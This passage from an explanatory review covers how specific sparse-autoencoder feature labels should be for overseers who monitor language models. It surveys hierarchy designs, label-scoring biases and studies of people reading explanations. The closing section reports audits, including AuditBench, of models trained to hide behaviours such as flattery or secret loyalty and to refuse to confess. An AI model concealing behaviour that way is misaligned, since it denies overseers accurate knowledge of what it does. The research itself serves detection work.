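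With this design, a narrow feature can be active only when its broad feature is also active. Muchane and colleagues trained an SAE of this kind on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B processing Wikipedia text. They report that it reconstructed the activations better than a standard SAE and was at least as easy to interpret, with very little extra computation. But the limit of one narrow feature may not suit cases that belong to two kinds at once, such as a backdated invoice that also hides a loan.

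### What a good hierarchy requires

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared several of these designs using a common set of requirements. They call the broader feature the parent and the narrower one the child. Features should make sense individually, parents should be more general than their children, and children of the same parent should resemble one another. The other four requirements concern how parents and children activate together, and three of them have these measures:

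- Activation implication = P(parent active | child active)
- Refinement frequency = P(at least one child active | parent active)
- Conditional correlation = ρ(parent's strength, strongest child's strength), calculated over inputs on which at least one child is active

Here ρ is a rank correlation, which ranges from 1, when the two strengths rise together, to −1, when one falls as the other rises. The remaining requirement is that a parent is usually at least as strongly active as its child.

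In the fraud example, the three narrow features are the children. Each is active in one case, and the parent is inactive in all three, so activation implication is 0. No child is active in the parent's seven cases, so refinement frequency is also 0. If the parent activated on all ten frauds, activation implication would rise to 1 and refinement frequency to 0.3. A refinement frequency below 1 can be acceptable, because the dictionary may have no child for forged ledgers.

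Even the repaired parent feature could still weaken as its children strengthen. Suppose the parent's strengths in the three cases are 9, 6 and 3, while the children's are 2, 5 and 8. The parent is active in every case, but the conditional correlation is −1. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, as opposed to hard absorption, in which the parent does not activate. An overseer could then see "accounting fraud" only faintly active on a blatant invented sale and dismiss it as noise.

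### How the designs compared

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,140 features, on the activations of image models. One design was explicitly hierarchical. For the other five, they built a hierarchy after training by linking two features as parent and child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the child's activations, weighted by strength. The table gives averages for CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. The last column is the share of the variation in CLIP's activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

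| Design | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper | Variation not reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 2,120 | 80 | 11.0% |
| Separate groups of features | 974 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Matryoshka, nested numbers of active features | 3,341 | 1,147 | 11.2% |
| Hierarchical, as in Muchane and colleagues | 6,137 | 0 | 11.5% |
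| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 6.1% |

The standard SAE already contained sensible families of features, but child features were rarely active with their parents, and their strengths were inconsistent. Putting features into separate groups brought no real improvement. Nesting the dictionary sizes reduced hard absorption, but the SAE learned mostly abstract features, and parents were not clearly more general than their children.

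The design that nested the numbers of active features produced the only deep hierarchy. In one branch, a feature for birds sat above one for chickens, which sat above features for roosters, hens and eggs. Angels also appeared under birds, probably because of their wings. But around 1,700 of the design's features were active together with a sibling on more than half of the inputs that activated either one, so their labels would be hard to tell apart.

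As intended, the hierarchical design kept parent features active whenever their children were, but many of the children had no discernible meaning. For example, the children of a parent feature for the environment and pollution had no clear connection with either. This conflicts with the good results that Muchane and colleagues report, perhaps partly because they worked with text and Grandien and colleagues worked with images. An architecture can force two features to activate together without making one a subtype of the other.

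Matching pursuit chooses features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. It reconstructed CLIP's activations best but produced no hierarchy. When the researchers linked its features by a different measure, a parent feature was active in only about 12% of the cases in which its child was. The SAE that reconstructs a model's activations most accurately may therefore be one of the least suitable for labels at several levels of generality.

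Every design still showed soft absorption, with many families in which the parent feature weakened as its children strengthened. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with a consistent hierarchy could be more useful than a sparser one without it. Their results come from images, and their measures use image similarity instead of human judgement, so a hierarchy of fraud features in a language model would need its own test.

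Matryoshka designs do not remove the problem for language models either. Tian and colleagues studied seven kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, whose sensitivity also fell as the dictionaries grew.

### Whether the right unit is a feature at all

If the features depend on the size of the SAE's dictionary and how it was trained, it is unclear which set overseers should label. *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) argues that SAEs do not find a canonical set, meaning one that is correct for the model whichever SAE someone trains. The split between "l" and "L" shows why such a set is hard to find, since either one feature or two can be reasonable.

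Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features accounting for the largest share of activation were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. The average quality of a dictionary's labels can therefore overstate the quality of the labels an overseer sees most often.

Some researchers would rather label the model's own neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not natural units for people to understand, citing an image-model neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata re-examined that model, InceptionV1, and attributes the difficulty of interpreting its neurons to problems in its architecture and weak research tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

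Neurons have an important advantage over SAE features for labelling. An SAE is trained to keep few features active, which can lead it to split or silence them. If an SAE feature stays inactive on text that fits its label, either the label or the SAE could be at fault, whereas the same failure in a neuron means the label is wrong.

Neurons can also give compact explanations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how the open model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". About 200 neurons accounted for this behaviour almost completely, so neurons explain this task about as compactly as SAE features do.

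*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse and predictable. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested that paper's measure of sparsity on 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token. Google's largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest to keep its predictions almost unchanged, although these were a smaller share of its neurons.

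A single neuron may also cover too little or too much. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent related concepts. A label on any one of them would describe only part of what the model knows. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a different role involving tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would usually be right but would omit that role. Using neurons avoids the gaps that SAE training creates, but the model may still have no neuron for accounting fraud.

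Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons chosen partly by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given additional training. An overseer who already has many examples of invented sales may therefore do better to train a classifier on them and use labelled neurons or features to look for problems nobody has examples of yet.

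## How labels are written and which level the scoring rewards

A language model that labels a feature usually gets no instruction about how general to be. It may write "dishonesty", "accounting fraud" or "backdated supplier invoices", depending on the examples it sees and the words it tends to use. If researchers keep only the labels that score well, the scoring method also affects how general the remaining labels are. One of these influences can favor general labels while another favors specific ones.

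### From examples to a label

The labelling model usually works from a feature's top-activating examples. The research group EleutherAI also gives it data on how strongly each token activated the feature and a list of the tokens the feature makes more likely. Such a list could have improved the description of the neuron that adds the word "John", because that description covered only the texts that activate the neuron.

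For the detection score, another language model, the judge, uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. EleutherAI treats the label as a classifier that should have high recall (the share of activating passages that the label matches) and high precision (the share of matching passages that activate the feature). A label that is too broad tends to have poor precision, and one that is too narrow tends to have poor recall.

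Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *SAEVerbalizer* that this procedure describes what the examples share instead of what the feature represents. Any set of examples shares many things. Ten emails about backdated supplier invoices all concern invoices, fraud and dishonesty, so the label depends on which of these the labelling model mentions.

### Why similar examples suggest a narrow label

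People face the same problem when they learn a word from examples. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, imagine a learner who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. If the next three feps are also Dalmatians, all three meanings still fit, but if "fep" meant dog, this would be a coincidence, because four randomly chosen dogs would rarely all be Dalmatians.

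Xu and Tenenbaum call the rule behind this inference the size principle. If a meaning h covers size(h) things, and the examples X are a random sample of n of them, the probability of getting those examples is

P(X | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

If any example falls outside h, the probability is zero. For each meaning, the learner multiplies this probability by the prior, which is how plausible the meaning seemed beforehand, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

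The next table applies the rule to the bookkeeping feature, with invented sizes and priors. Every example is a backdated supplier invoice.

| Possible meaning | Size | Prior | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated supplier invoices | 1 | 10% | 58% | 99% |
| Accounting fraud | 10 | 70% | 41% | 0.7% |
| Dishonesty | 100 | 20% | 1% | under 0.001% |

After one example, the three products are 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, 0.7 × 1/10 = 0.07 and 0.2 × 1/100 = 0.002. They add up to 0.172, so the narrow meaning gets 0.1/0.172, or 58%. Two more backdated invoices raise this to 99%, although the other two meanings remain possible. If the other two examples were instead an invented sale and a hidden loan, the narrow meaning would be impossible and "accounting fraud" would get more than 99.9%.

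Adults generalised in much this way in Xu and Tenenbaum's first experiment, whose results Lake reproduces in *Taxonomic organization and the basic level*. After seeing one Dalmatian as an example of a new word, they applied the word to most of the other dogs in the test but to relatively few other animals. After three Dalmatians they applied it almost only to Dalmatians, and after three different dogs, to dogs in general.

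The rule assumes that the examples are a random sample of everything the word covers, but top-activating examples are not. If a feature covers all accounting fraud but activates most strongly on backdated invoices, its top examples will be backdated invoices. When all three meanings predict the examples equally well, the probabilities stay at their priors, with "accounting fraud" at 70%. A labelling model that treated the examples as a random sample would assign 99% probability to the wrong meaning.

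Xu and Tenenbaum note that the size principle is rational only to the extent that random sampling is a fair assumption. Giving the labelling model examples from the whole range of activation strengths would make the assumption fairer. But they tested adults and children, and a language model may not weigh examples the same way.

Examples can also share two properties that do not belong to the same taxonomy. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) describes how this can happen with reasoning. A model can express the same kind of reasoning in many ways, but a few words may reliably accompany it. An SAE that can keep only a few features active can then learn a feature for those words and fail to capture the rest.

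Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, illustrate this with the word "wait", which models often write when they abandon a plan. "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but no change of plan, and someone can propose a different route without saying "wait". If the top examples all contain both the word and a change of plan, the labelling model may write "reconsidering a plan" for a feature that responds only to the word.

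Better wording would make this label accurate but would not give the overseer a feature for reconsidering. Wang and colleagues got closer to such a feature by training an SAE on activations averaged over longer stretches of text. After they removed telltale words, this SAE detected 66% of the passages with a change of plan, while two SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5%.

### The words a language model tends to choose

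In the table above, "accounting fraud" has the highest prior, which assumes that the labeller favours middle-level terms. Language models learn from human writing, so they might also favour basic names, as people do.

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, asked two open models to describe the main subject of 28,250 pictures in as few words as possible. Llama 3.2 used the basic category name in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%. When the researchers told the models to answer as experts, the figures fell to 54% and 49%. They compare this drop to human experts' use of narrower names.

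The preference seems much weaker than in people, since nearly every name in Rosch and colleagues' naming test was basic. The researchers checked only whether an answer contained the expected word, so their measure doesn't show how many of the other answers were too broad, too narrow or wrong. The expert prompt made the models name their profession first, which used up part of a 30-token limit and could have cut some descriptions short.

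Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to labelling in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*. They gave eight open models lists of up to ten kinds of the same thing, which Italian speakers had named, and tested which category the models rated most likely. The models picked the right basic category, such as "fir", from 187 options in 84% to 98% of cases. They picked the right superordinate category, such as "plant", in only 38% to 64% of cases, although there were just 12 options.

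A language model given ten different frauds may therefore produce "accounting fraud" more readily than "dishonesty". But the models never had to choose between a basic and a superordinate name. The lists also often contained the basic name. For example, the Italian for "Christmas tree", *abete di Natale*, includes the word for "fir".

The same study suggests caution with very narrow labels. When the models had to name kinds of things themselves, only 82% of the best model's answers appeared anywhere in a large collection of Italian text. The rest included plausible inventions such as "red California fir". A model writing specific labels may likewise add plausible details that the examples don't support.

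### Why a broad label can score well

The main risk discussed so far is that a label is too narrow, but researchers who study automated labels often complain that the labels are too broad. The way researchers score labels may be part of the reason.

In this invented test, a feature activates on 100 of 10,000 passages. Every passage that matches a narrower label also matches the broader ones.

| Label | Passages it matches | Of these, active | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
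|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | 1,000 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Accounting fraud | 150 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Backdated supplier invoices | 30 | 28 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of active passages that a label matches and the share of inactive passages that it correctly leaves out. "Dishonesty" has the highest balanced accuracy because it wrongly matches only 905 of the 9,900 inactive passages, or 9%. But those 905 wrong matches outnumber its 95 correct ones almost ten to one, so an overseer who relied on this label would expect the feature to be active in many conversations where it is not.

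F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is highest for "accounting fraud" only because the test keeps active passages as rare as they are in ordinary text. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the F1 scores would be 0.93, 0.89 and 0.44, and "dishonesty" would come first again.

Tests with equal numbers of active and inactive passages are common because they require less reading. If passages were chosen at random, a judge would have to read about 100 to find one that activates this feature. Wang and colleagues, for example, test each label on four active and four inactive passages. If the four inactive ones were a random sample, "dishonesty" would have a 68% chance (0.909⁴) of matching none of them, and the test would miss the label's main fault.

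Researchers call this tendency to favor overly general labels recall bias. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" scores high on a widely used measure, although it is much too general. The paper warns that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

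*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also finds that automated descriptions tend to be too broad. The paper addresses this by testing descriptions on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. For a fraud feature, such a sentence might describe a lie that doesn't involve money.

The choice of inactive passages can change which label scores highest. This table shows the balanced accuracy of the same three labels with three sets of inactive passages.

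| Inactive passages in the test | Dishonesty | Accounting fraud | Backdated supplier invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Only those about dishonesty | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Only those about accounting fraud | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

For the same feature, the broadest label scores highest when the inactive passages are random, the middle one when they describe other kinds of dishonesty, and the narrowest when they describe other accounting frauds. So a researcher who reports that labels at one level score best should also report where the inactive passages came from.

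One solution is to run a small test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, then correct the precision for how rarely the feature activates. The correction requires a good estimate of how often the label matches inactive passages. The label "accounting fraud" matches about one in 140 of them, so a test with only a handful of inactive passages would usually find no errors.

An overseer can't conclude from a high score alone, even on a careful test, that an SAE has found something meaningful in the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines were competitive with fully trained SAEs on four common measures.

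### When many features share one label

A label may describe a feature well but fail to identify it because other features have the same label, a problem called label collision. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured it in a public collection of 722 features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Experts had labelled these features by hand with only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features.

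McCann also calculated how much information a label gives about which feature it belongs to. Identifying one of 722 equally likely features takes log₂(722) = 9.50 bits. If c features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂(c) bits to identify the feature. This averaged 2.85 bits across all the features, so the labels supplied 6.65 of the 9.50 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about seven features, but a reader given the label "plural nouns" must choose among the 101 features that share it.

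The experts had noticed some of the differences and wrote in their notes that one "plural nouns" feature activates in algebra, another in scientific text and another in several languages. The labels averaged only three words and didn't include these details.

A detection score can't reveal a collision because it is computed for one feature at a time. If ten features activate on different kinds of accounting fraud, "accounting fraud" may get a good score for each, and the scores won't show that the overseer can't tell the features apart. McCann argues that choosing labels by this score will therefore favour generic descriptions that are true of the whole group.

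These figures may not apply to other dictionaries. The collection is heavy on grammar, and its fifteen most common labels all concern nouns, verbs, or the pronouns "she" and "he". Grammar has many fine distinctions but few short names for them, so features for deception might collide less. The features also come from two models and different layers. The 101 "plural nouns" features span 18 layers, and some may represent the same thing at different stages of processing. McCann accepts that some collisions are harmless for this reason. An overseer who works with one SAE on one layer would see fewer repeats.

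McCann counted only identical labels, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different, though many readers would not know how the two features differ. McCann expects labels written by language models to be identical more often than the ones counted, but has not measured this.

### Comparing a feature with its neighbours

McCann proposes a discrimination score, which tests whether a label distinguishes its feature from similar ones. To score the label of a feature f, researchers find the k other features that activate on the most similar sets of passages. For each of these neighbours, they collect pairs of passages in which one activates f but not the neighbour, and the other activates the neighbour but not f. The judge sees only the label of f and estimates how likely each passage is to activate f. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher estimate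 to the passage that activates f.

A feature for backdated supplier invoices might have eight neighbours. If all eight cover other accounting frauds, the label "accounting fraud" fits both passages in every pair, so the judge can only guess and the label scores about 0.5. If two neighbours cover other accounting frauds and six cover honest bookkeeping, the label can score up to (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.88. The discrimination score therefore measures what Murphy and Brownell called distinctiveness, which a detection score does not measure.

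Labels that are too narrow also lose points. If a feature covers all accounting fraud but its label is "backdated supplier invoices", the judge has to guess on every pair in which neither passage mentions an invoice.

McCann estimates that with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the method takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. McCann has not tried the method on real labels, so it is unclear how much it would change them. The result will also depend on how researchers choose the neighbours.

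McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A label shared by 100 features, such as "plural nouns", would lose 99% of its score. But a labelling model could avoid the penalty by writing "plural nouns 1", "plural nouns 2" and so on, and the numbers would give the overseer no new information. The method would also penalise correct labels when several features represent the same thing.

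### Setting the level deliberately

Researchers can also decide in advance how specific labels should be. Meng and colleagues had a language model grade labels from Neuronpedia on how specific they were, how consistently the examples supported them, and how coherent the examples were. Grading support is sensible because grading specificity alone would reward invented details.

Meng and colleagues used the labels that passed to train a model that describes a feature from its direction alone, without any activating examples. In the version they analysed most thoroughly, the model's descriptions agreed with the existing labels for 56% of a random sample of features with especially good labels, and for 80.5% of a similar sample from the start of the dictionary. Early features in a Matryoshka dictionary like this one tend to be broad, so broad features may be easier to describe this way. The researchers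 caution that agreement does not prove a description correct, because the existing labels came from activating examples. A model trained on those labels may also learn to write at their usual level of generality.

Ma and colleagues instead revise each description repeatedly and divide it into components. They report that both changes improve the descriptions. For example, a label could list "accounting fraud" and "supplier invoices" separately, which would make it easier to see which part a counterexample disproves.

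Users can also choose the level themselves. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, built a tool for image models that accepts the user's own lists of concepts, which can include a separate list for each level of detail. A second model marks where each concept appears in a set of pictures. The tool then searches for the concept, or combination of concepts, whose marked areas best fit the areas that activate a neuron. It measures the fit by intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. This ranks labels in the same order as F1. In the invented test with 10,000 passages, the three labels would get 0.09, 0.47 and 0.27, so this measure would select "accounting fraud".

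La Rosa and Gilpin tried the tool on a model that identifies species of birds. An older method with a fixed list of everyday concepts produced labels such as "bird" and "animal", which are correct but useless when every picture shows a bird. Given lists of species, colours and body parts, the new tool found that one neuron responded to certain species and colours and to particular parts of the bird. Users can add a missing concept and run the search again, and a concept that fits badly does no harm because the search discards it.

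The researchers also asked 100 people how many of the concepts in each label were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The new labels averaged 4.30 and the fixed-list labels 2.59. Ratings of whether the concepts had the right level of detail were almost equal, averaging 3.27 and 3.22. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that non-experts find it hard to give "bird" a low rating. An overseer may be similarly reluctant to reject "dishonesty" as a label for a fraud feature, because it is true.

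For an overseer who wants middle-level labels, software could predict which terms people treat as basic. In *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020) trained a classifier to do this for WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Two of the researchers first judged whether each of 518 tools, fruits and musical instruments was basic. The classifier used clues such as a concept's depth in the hierarchy, the lengths of its definition and name, and how often the name appears in books. Its balanced accuracy was 0.84 across all three subjects and 0.95 for fruit.

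When one of the subjects was missing from the training data, balanced accuracy on that subject was only 0.62 to 0.69. Adjusting the clues from the hierarchy for each subject's average raised this to between 0.68 and 0.84. Fraud would also be a new subject, and probably a harder one. The classifier learned from two researchers' opinions, not from reaction times or attribute lists, and the researchers disagreed about 65 of the 518 concepts. For example, one thought "berry" was basic, while the other chose "strawberry" and "blackberry". On these disputed concepts, the classifier did little better than guessing.

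Hollink and colleagues do not think the basic term is always the best choice. They point out that people who index a digital library are often advised to choose the most specific term they can. An overseer who searches thousands of labels for one kind of fraud is using them as an index, so even a correctly predicted basic term could be too general.

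## What experiments with people reading explanations have found

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how general or specific feature labels should be. In such a test, researchers would plant problems in a model, give several groups of people the same features with labels at different levels, and count how many problems each group found and how many harmless features it reported by mistake. Some studies vary how general an explanation is but do not measure fault-finding, while others measure whether people or programs find faults but do not vary the level. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compares explanations made of 8, 16 and 32 concepts, which changes how much people have to read but not how general the explanation is.

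### A classifier that explains itself at two levels

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, built a classifier that labels each image at two levels, such as "dog" and "Tibetan mastiff", with an explanation for each label. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on concepts that people can read, such as "has fur", and then predicts a category from those scores alone. Most such models have one list of concepts and one list of categories, but this one has two of each, and it uses general concepts to predict the basic category and specific concepts to predict the subordinate one. The researchers left out broader categories such as "animal" because the concepts that define them, such as being alive or breathing, are hard to see in a picture.

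Fifty people rated this classifier's explanations for 35 pictures, along with those from an earlier classifier with a single level. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how much each explanation helped them understand why the classifier had chosen the correct category, and how far they agreed that the explanation was accurate. The two-level explanations averaged 3.39 for helpfulness and 3.38 for accuracy, compared with 2.85 and 2.84 for the single-level ones. About half of the helpfulness ratings for the two-level explanations were 4 or 5, compared with a third for the single-level ones.

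Neither question measures error detection. The first tells people the correct category, so their answers can't show whether they would notice a wrong prediction. Xie and colleagues give an example of how someone might correct an error, in which the concept "a bell" leads the classifier to predict "church" and an expert shifts the concept's weight to "bell tower". But they treat the hierarchy's value for debugging as mainly a qualitative question and leave measuring it to later work.

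The ratings also don't show which level people found helpful, because nobody saw the new classifier's basic or subordinate explanations alone. The new classifier also used more concepts and was more accurate than the old one (about 75.5% against 72.0% on the collection that supplied the pictures), so people may have preferred it partly because its reasons were better. Xie and colleagues tested whether the extra concepts alone could explain the gain in accuracy by giving the old classifier the same number, and it reached only 72.1%. They did not repeat this test with the raters.

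### Broad explanations and wrong ones

In a study of railway safety, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) found signs that people mark explanations down for being general, which would make high ratings a poor guide. Thirty-three people evaluated an AI system that supposedly classified scenes as dangerous or not. There was no real AI, and Müller prepared all the material by hand. Participants saw each decision, then five snippets from other pictures that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised in the scene. They then rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100.

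The examples in this table are for a scene in which someone is walking on the tracks. The ratings are averages over all the scenes.

| Type of explanation | What the five snippets show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | people walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| General | people on tracks, doing various things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | people standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Varying position | people walking, on tracks or elsewhere | 39.9 |
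| Irrelevant | people in blue jeans | 31.9 |

People rated the general snippets lower than the precise ones, and about the same as snippets that consistently showed the wrong action. Müller had expected people to rate the general snippets as highly as the precise ones, because the danger comes from being on the tracks and not from walking. When people mentioned the variety among the snippets, they almost always criticised it.

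An overseer could make a similar mistake when looking at a feature's examples. A backdated invoice, an invented sale and a hidden loan look less alike than three backdated invoices, so a feature for accounting fraud in general might seem less trustworthy than a narrow one. A label might prevent this mistake. The snippets had no captions, and Müller suggests that a phrase such as "being on tracks" could help people see what the snippets have in common.

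Participants also judged whether each decision was correct, but they did this before seeing the snippets, so their judgements can't show whether a general or a precise explanation helps people catch errors. Müller proposes that future studies vary the level of abstraction in small steps to see whether there is an optimal level.

### Leaving out details that make no difference

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, measured people's performance instead of their opinions. They taught 99 people made-up rules for classifying flowers, mushrooms and cacti, such as a rule for which flowers have a scent. For each rule, people saw two examples with an explanation of why the rule applied, then classified six new cases without explanations.

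One group read full explanations. A second read explanations that merged details leading to the same result, so that a flower's habitat was described as "water or mud" instead of "water". A third read explanations that left out details that were the same in every case, and a fourth read explanations with both changes.

People whose explanations merged details made fewer mistakes than people who read the full versions. Removing details alone did not reliably improve accuracy. People whose explanations both merged and removed details answered faster than those who read the full versions. Confidence did not differ reliably between the groups. The evidence is fairly weak because three of the four groups had only 15 to 19 people and the overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049).

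Merging details makes an explanation more general, so this result somewhat supports using labels broader than the narrowest ones. But the researchers knew the rules and merged only details that made no difference to the answer in any of their cases. An overseer often doesn't know which details matter. Merging "backdated invoices" and "reissued invoices" into "invoices with changed dates" would be harmless if the model treated them alike, but would hide the main finding if only one of them involved fraud.

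People also recognised 82% of the cases that fitted the rule, but rejected only 70% of those that didn't. The type of explanation did not reliably change this gap. If the same is true of labels, overseers will find it harder to notice that a label does not apply than to see that it does.

### Looking for a fault that nobody has mentioned

People in these studies knew what they were supposed to judge, but an overseer may have to notice a problem that no one has described to them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers that relied on a false cue. Such a classifier might diagnose arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray instead of from the knee.

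The researchers made defective classifiers by adding a cue (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one category. They counted a classifier as defective if it switched more than 85% of the pictures it had placed in other categories to that category when they added the cue.

Two hundred people then assessed classifiers of dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. One group received a warning about possible false cues and the other did not. Some people saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

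- a heatmap of the parts of the picture that influenced the prediction
- scores for how much the prediction depended on each concept in a list
- the training pictures that had influenced the prediction most

They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Defective classifier, no warning | Defective classifier, warning |
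|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of defective classifiers from 4 to 3. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the classifiers.

The concept scores depend on someone having listed the right concept. In tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found no reliable difference between the scores of sound and defective classifiers when the list left out the false cue. The scores did not reliably reveal the blurred background even when it was on the list.

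SAE features have an advantage here because nobody has to think of the concepts in advance, so a dictionary might contain a feature for the hospital's tag even if no overseer had thought of it. The overseer would still have to realise from the label that the feature was important. "Hospital tags on X-rays" would be an obviously bad reason for a diagnosis, while "text in images" might look harmless. This experiment shows that people can get more from the same explanation when they already suspect a certain kind of fault. It can't show how much the difference between a specific and a general label matters, because the researchers did not vary how specific the concepts were.

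Overseers can also form suspicions from a model's known mistakes. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) built a tool that picks out the 20 features most informative about an image classifier's errors, then looks for simple rules that predict when the classifier fails. The classifier they examined misclassified about 31% of purse pictures, but about 42% of those in which one feature was weak. The feature's example pictures suggest that it responds to buckles, so the classifier seems to rely too much on buckles.

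In user studies, the pictures helped people understand the features, and the findings helped engineers with debugging. These people were confirming what a feature meant after software had found it. The software needed thousands of pictures with known correct answers, and an overseer worried about deception rarely has a comparable collection of known lies.

### Evidence that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a false cue even if people don't notice it. They replaced the human reader with a program. For each of three cues, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They trained the program on explanations from 70 classifiers of each kind, then tested whether it could tell from the remaining 60 classifiers' explanations which ones relied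 on the cue. Random guesses would be right half the time.

The program was right 57% to 74% of the time with concept explanations, depending on the cue and the pictures. It was right 68% to 89% of the time with influential training pictures and 72% to 100% with heatmaps. Some of the heatmaps it classified almost perfectly contained nothing a person would obviously recognise as a sign of a false cue.

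This is consistent with Adebayo and colleagues' results, because a person may fail to use information that a program can use. The program also had an advantage over the participants who received no warning, because it was trained on explanations from 140 classifiers, with the correct answer for each, and tested on the same cue. An overseer looking for a new kind of misbehaviour has no such examples to learn from.

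The result suggests caution about what an overseer can conclude from reading labels and finding nothing. Concept explanations gave the program the least help in five of the six comparisons. Cardozo and colleagues attribute this partly to how little information they contain, as they have far fewer numbers than a heatmap. A three-word label also leaves out most of what a feature's activations contain. Making the label more general or more specific would change which information it keeps, but the study doesn't show which level would keep the evidence an overseer needs.

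### Audits that use feature descriptions

Audits for hidden behaviour come closer to an overseer's actual work. Researchers train a model to do something that it conceals, and investigators then try to discover what it is. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) cites a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues as an example, and describes such audits as checking whether investigators can find the root cause with behavioural tests, data analysis and SAE tools. When investigators can use all three, their success does not show how much the feature labels contributed.

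Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the tools separately in *AuditBench*. They created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model it was investigating, and in some runs it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

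The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs by conversation alone. Access to SAE features helped little on any type of model. The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the model and collected the 50 most active features at each token. It then discarded tokens whose features had no common theme, on the assumption that these were probably noise.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can turn up useful evidence and still not help the investigator. The investigator may use the tool too little, fail to separate the evidence from noise, or fail to turn it into a hypothesis. How specific the labels are could plausibly affect the last two problems. A specific label such as "praise for mediocre poems" might stand out from the noise, while a general one such as "flattery" would be easier to turn into a hypothesis about the model's behaviour. However, the benchmark did not vary how specific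 the labels were, and a human investigator might use the labels differently.

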